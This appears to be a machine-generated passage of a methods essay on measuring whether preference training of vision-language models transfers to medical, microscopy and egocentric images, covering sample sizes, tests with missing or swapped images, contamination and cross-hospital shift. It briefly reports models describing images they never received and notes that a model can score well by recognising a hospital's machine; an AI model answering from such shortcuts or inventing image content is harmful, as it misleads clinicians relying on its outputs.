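of cases. Errors that favour one model are worse, because they create a false difference that more cases won't remove. The check should therefore include answers from all the models in the comparison. About 300 cases per domain would measure an agreement rate of 80 per cent to within 4.5 points.

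Experts should also read many answers from the same model. Karouzos and colleagues found that one of their models had started to use the same template to summarise unrelated news articles, beginning with "The article discusses". Their judge missed this because each summary was fluent on its own.

### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers commonly ask for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, distinguishing an accuracy of 60 per cent from one of 63 per cent takes

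$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.63 \times 0.37)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}130$$

cases per model, or about 4,200 with the usual correction for whole numbers. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent.

Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. As with the MMMU scores before and after training, only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If these make up 20 per cent, the formula becomes

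$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.20}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}750$$

Larger differences need far fewer cases:

| Difference in accuracy | Separate cases for each model | Shared cases, one model right on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% against 63% | 4,200 per model | 1,750 |
| 60% against 65% | 1,510 per model | 630 |
| 60% against 70% | 375 per model | 160 |

Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a three-point difference because it assumes the test records the probability each model assigned to the right answer, not just whether the model gave that answer.

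Estimating the transfer ratio requires more cases. In the example with a ratio of 0.25, photograph DPO beat photograph SFT by one point. Detecting that gain would take about 15,700 shared cases under the same assumptions. With 1,750 cases, each gain has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors in the two gains are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about −0.3 to 1.0, which includes both slight harm and almost complete transfer.

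Several questions about one image also provide less information than the same number of questions about different images. The SLAKE test set that Kim and colleagues used has 1,061 questions but only 96 images. If the correlation between scores on the same image were 0.1, those questions would carry about as much information as 530 independent ones. The effect can be larger, as Miller found on a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Researchers should therefore base sample size on the number of patients for medical images and the number of camera wearers for egocentric images.

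Existing tests vary widely in the smallest difference they can detect. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models, calculates this difference at 80 per cent power as 0.008 on one benchmark and 0.087 on another. Scores for single organs on Ding and colleagues' Med-RewardBench have standard errors of several points, so that benchmark can't detect small differences between specialties.

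Human evaluations often collect too few ratings to detect small differences reliably. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common design for human evaluations at a language-processing conference used three raters and 100 items. In the paper's simulations with typical variation between raters, that design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a small study, a small real effect will also reach statistical significance only if it is overestimated.

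The experiment would involve 12 comparisons, one for each pairing of a training domain with a different test domain. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 46 per cent. The researchers should therefore name their main comparisons in advance. If they choose the three that train on photographs and test on another domain, a stricter significance threshold for each would raise the requirement from 1,750 to about 2,330 shared cases per domain.

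### Removing and swapping the images

A model can do well on an image test without using the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put questions from six benchmarks to four leading models of the time and silently left out the images. The models often described the missing images in detail, and on average they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of three of these models on MicroVQA, the microscopy test, and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical questions. The figures without images follow from the published counts of correct answers:

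| Model | MicroVQA with images | MicroVQA without | MedXpertQA-MM with images | MedXpertQA-MM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without the images than it gained from adding them. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained more from the images than it scored without them on both tests. Their broader warning still holds. They also trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists on unseen questions.

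How researchers remove the image affects the result. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A test that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how accurately a model can answer from the text alone.

In the transfer experiment, every model should answer the medical questions with and without the images. Suppose photograph SFT scores 51 with images and 40 without, and photograph DPO scores 54 and 43. DPO gained three points, but the images add 11 points for both models, so the gain probably came from using the text better.

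Another option is to delete every question that any of the models can answer without its image, a procedure that Asadi and colleagues call B-Clean. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. B-Clean pushes scores down because it keeps only questions that the models guessed wrongly from the text. Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Reporting scores with and without images avoids this problem and keeps all the questions.

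Swapping images is a stricter test. A reward model chooses between the same two answers for each of two X-rays, and each answer is correct for only one of them. A model that ignores the images chooses the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half of the choices right. If a case counts only when both choices are right, that model scores zero.

The answers also need to be similar in length and style. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 68 per cent of RLHF-V's pairs but only 32 per cent of POVID's. A model that learned from RLHF-V to favour longer answers would pick the wrong answer in most of POVID's pairs.

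Matching lengths does not remove every cue in the wording, so Li, Wen and colleagues used a second check. They trained a reward model without images and split the pairs from an unfamiliar dataset by whether it ranked them correctly. The normal reward model, which received images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. A large gap on X-rays would suggest that the reward model relies on the same wording cues.

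### Test cases that the model has already seen

Public benchmarks often end up in training data. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised models' accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns or even some of its questions.

The safest test uses private cases collected after the base model's training data was. Researchers should also search the training pairs for copies and near copies of the test images, and keep all images of one patient, or all egocentric recordings from one home, on the same side of the training-test split. If the model does much better on public cases than on equally difficult private ones, some of the public cases were probably in its training data.

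Training data for any part of the model can contaminate the evaluation. If the image encoder was trained on a hospital's X-rays, images from that hospital are not a valid outside test, even if the preference pairs contain only photographs.

### Another hospital is a new domain too

X-rays from two hospitals can differ in the machines, the patients and the way doctors write reports. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) studied such shifts with four public collections of chest X-rays. None of the models had preference training, but the design shows what a test across hospitals involves.

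They first trained image classifiers on NIH ChestX-ray14 and tested them on CheXpert, a collection from another institution. The task was to detect seven findings that both collections label, including pneumonia and collapsed lung. The researchers did not use CheXpert's labels to train the classifiers, choose settings or decide when to stop training. The scores are AUC, the probability that a classifier gives an X-ray with the finding a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

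| How the network started | Only the final classifier trained | Last part of the network trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled everyday images (ImageNet) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Trained on unlabelled chest X-rays (BYOL) | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Starting from chest X-rays seems to help, though the advantage is smaller when more of the network is trained. Bouaziz and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, because they no longer have the results of the individual runs. They also give no matching scores on NIH images, so we can't tell from the table how much accuracy was lost by changing hospitals. In a separate experiment on CheXpert alone, 13 networks averaged between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Something probably went wrong in that experiment, which is a reason to treat the other figures with some caution.

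The second part of the study dealt with images and text together. The researchers trained models to match X-rays with reports from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested them on OpenI. For each X-ray, a model had to rank its own report among the top ten candidates:

| Test | Candidates | Chance | Started from ImageNet | Started from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest, the training collection | 15,000 | 0.07% | 0.24% | 0.26% |
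| OpenI, the outside collection | 6,800 | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.22% |

The results on OpenI are close to chance, but the models did almost as badly on PadChest. They had learned so little in their own domain that there was hardly anything to transfer, which is the same problem a small denominator causes for the transfer ratio. The test was also very strict, since it counted a report as wrong even if its text was identical to the right one.

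Bouaziz and colleagues then tested whether the encoders retained information about an image's source. Linear probes on the frozen encoders could recover which folder of the OpenI collection held the image. OpenI doesn't identify hospitals, so the folders are only a rough stand-in for the source. Methods that removed this information also tended to make the encoder less useful for detecting disease, and the method that removed the most information harmed detection the most.

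When disease rates differ between hospitals, a model can use an X-ray's source to predict the diagnosis. Suppose 40 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 10 per cent of those from another. A model that recognises the first hospital's machine can improve its score by reporting pneumonia more often for that machine's images, without getting better at detecting the disease. Researchers can check for this by measuring accuracy within each hospital separately and by keeping some hospitals out of the training data. The same approach works for microscope images from different laboratories and for egocentric images from wearers with different cameras and homes.

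Regulators give broadly similar guidance. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. These include keeping test data independent of training data, using data that represent the intended patients, and testing under clinically relevant conditions. Another is to focus on how well people and the software perform together, which requires measuring results when people use the software.

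### A smaller version

The obvious objection to the full experiment is its cost. If an expert needs one minute to grade an answer, three experts grading all nine models' answers on 1,750 cases would need almost 800 hours in total for a single domain. At $250 an hour, the rate for expert checkers on Multimodal RewardBench, that is nearly $200,000, excluding the cost of labelling training pairs and repeating runs.

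A smaller version could cover only photographs and chest X-rays. It needs the base model and the four trained copies that appear in the transfer ratio. The medical pairs could come from existing radiology reports, with one fact changed to make the rejected answer, so no expert would have to compare answers for training. The photograph pairs would need the same kind of edit. A few thousand pairs of each kind might be enough. When Karouzos and colleagues cut their synthetic news pairs by 90 per cent, the DPO model's win rate on news fell from 78.5 to 77.1 per cent, though their experiment involved only text.

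A program could score 630 questions with known answers, half from each of two hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists could then grade all five models' answers to 200 of these questions in about 50 hours, for $12,500. The tests with missing and swapped images cost little more than computing time.

This version could not detect gains much smaller than five points in accuracy, or nine points in the share of answers that radiologists accept. Because the edited pairs differ only in correctness, it would not show whether radiologists and photograph annotators prefer different kinds of answer. It would also not cover scientific or egocentric images, or performance in actual use.

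A negative result could still put an upper limit on the plausible gain. If photograph DPO beat photograph SFT by one point on the 630 questions, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. That would rule out a gain of five points for this model and these pairs, but not a gain of three.
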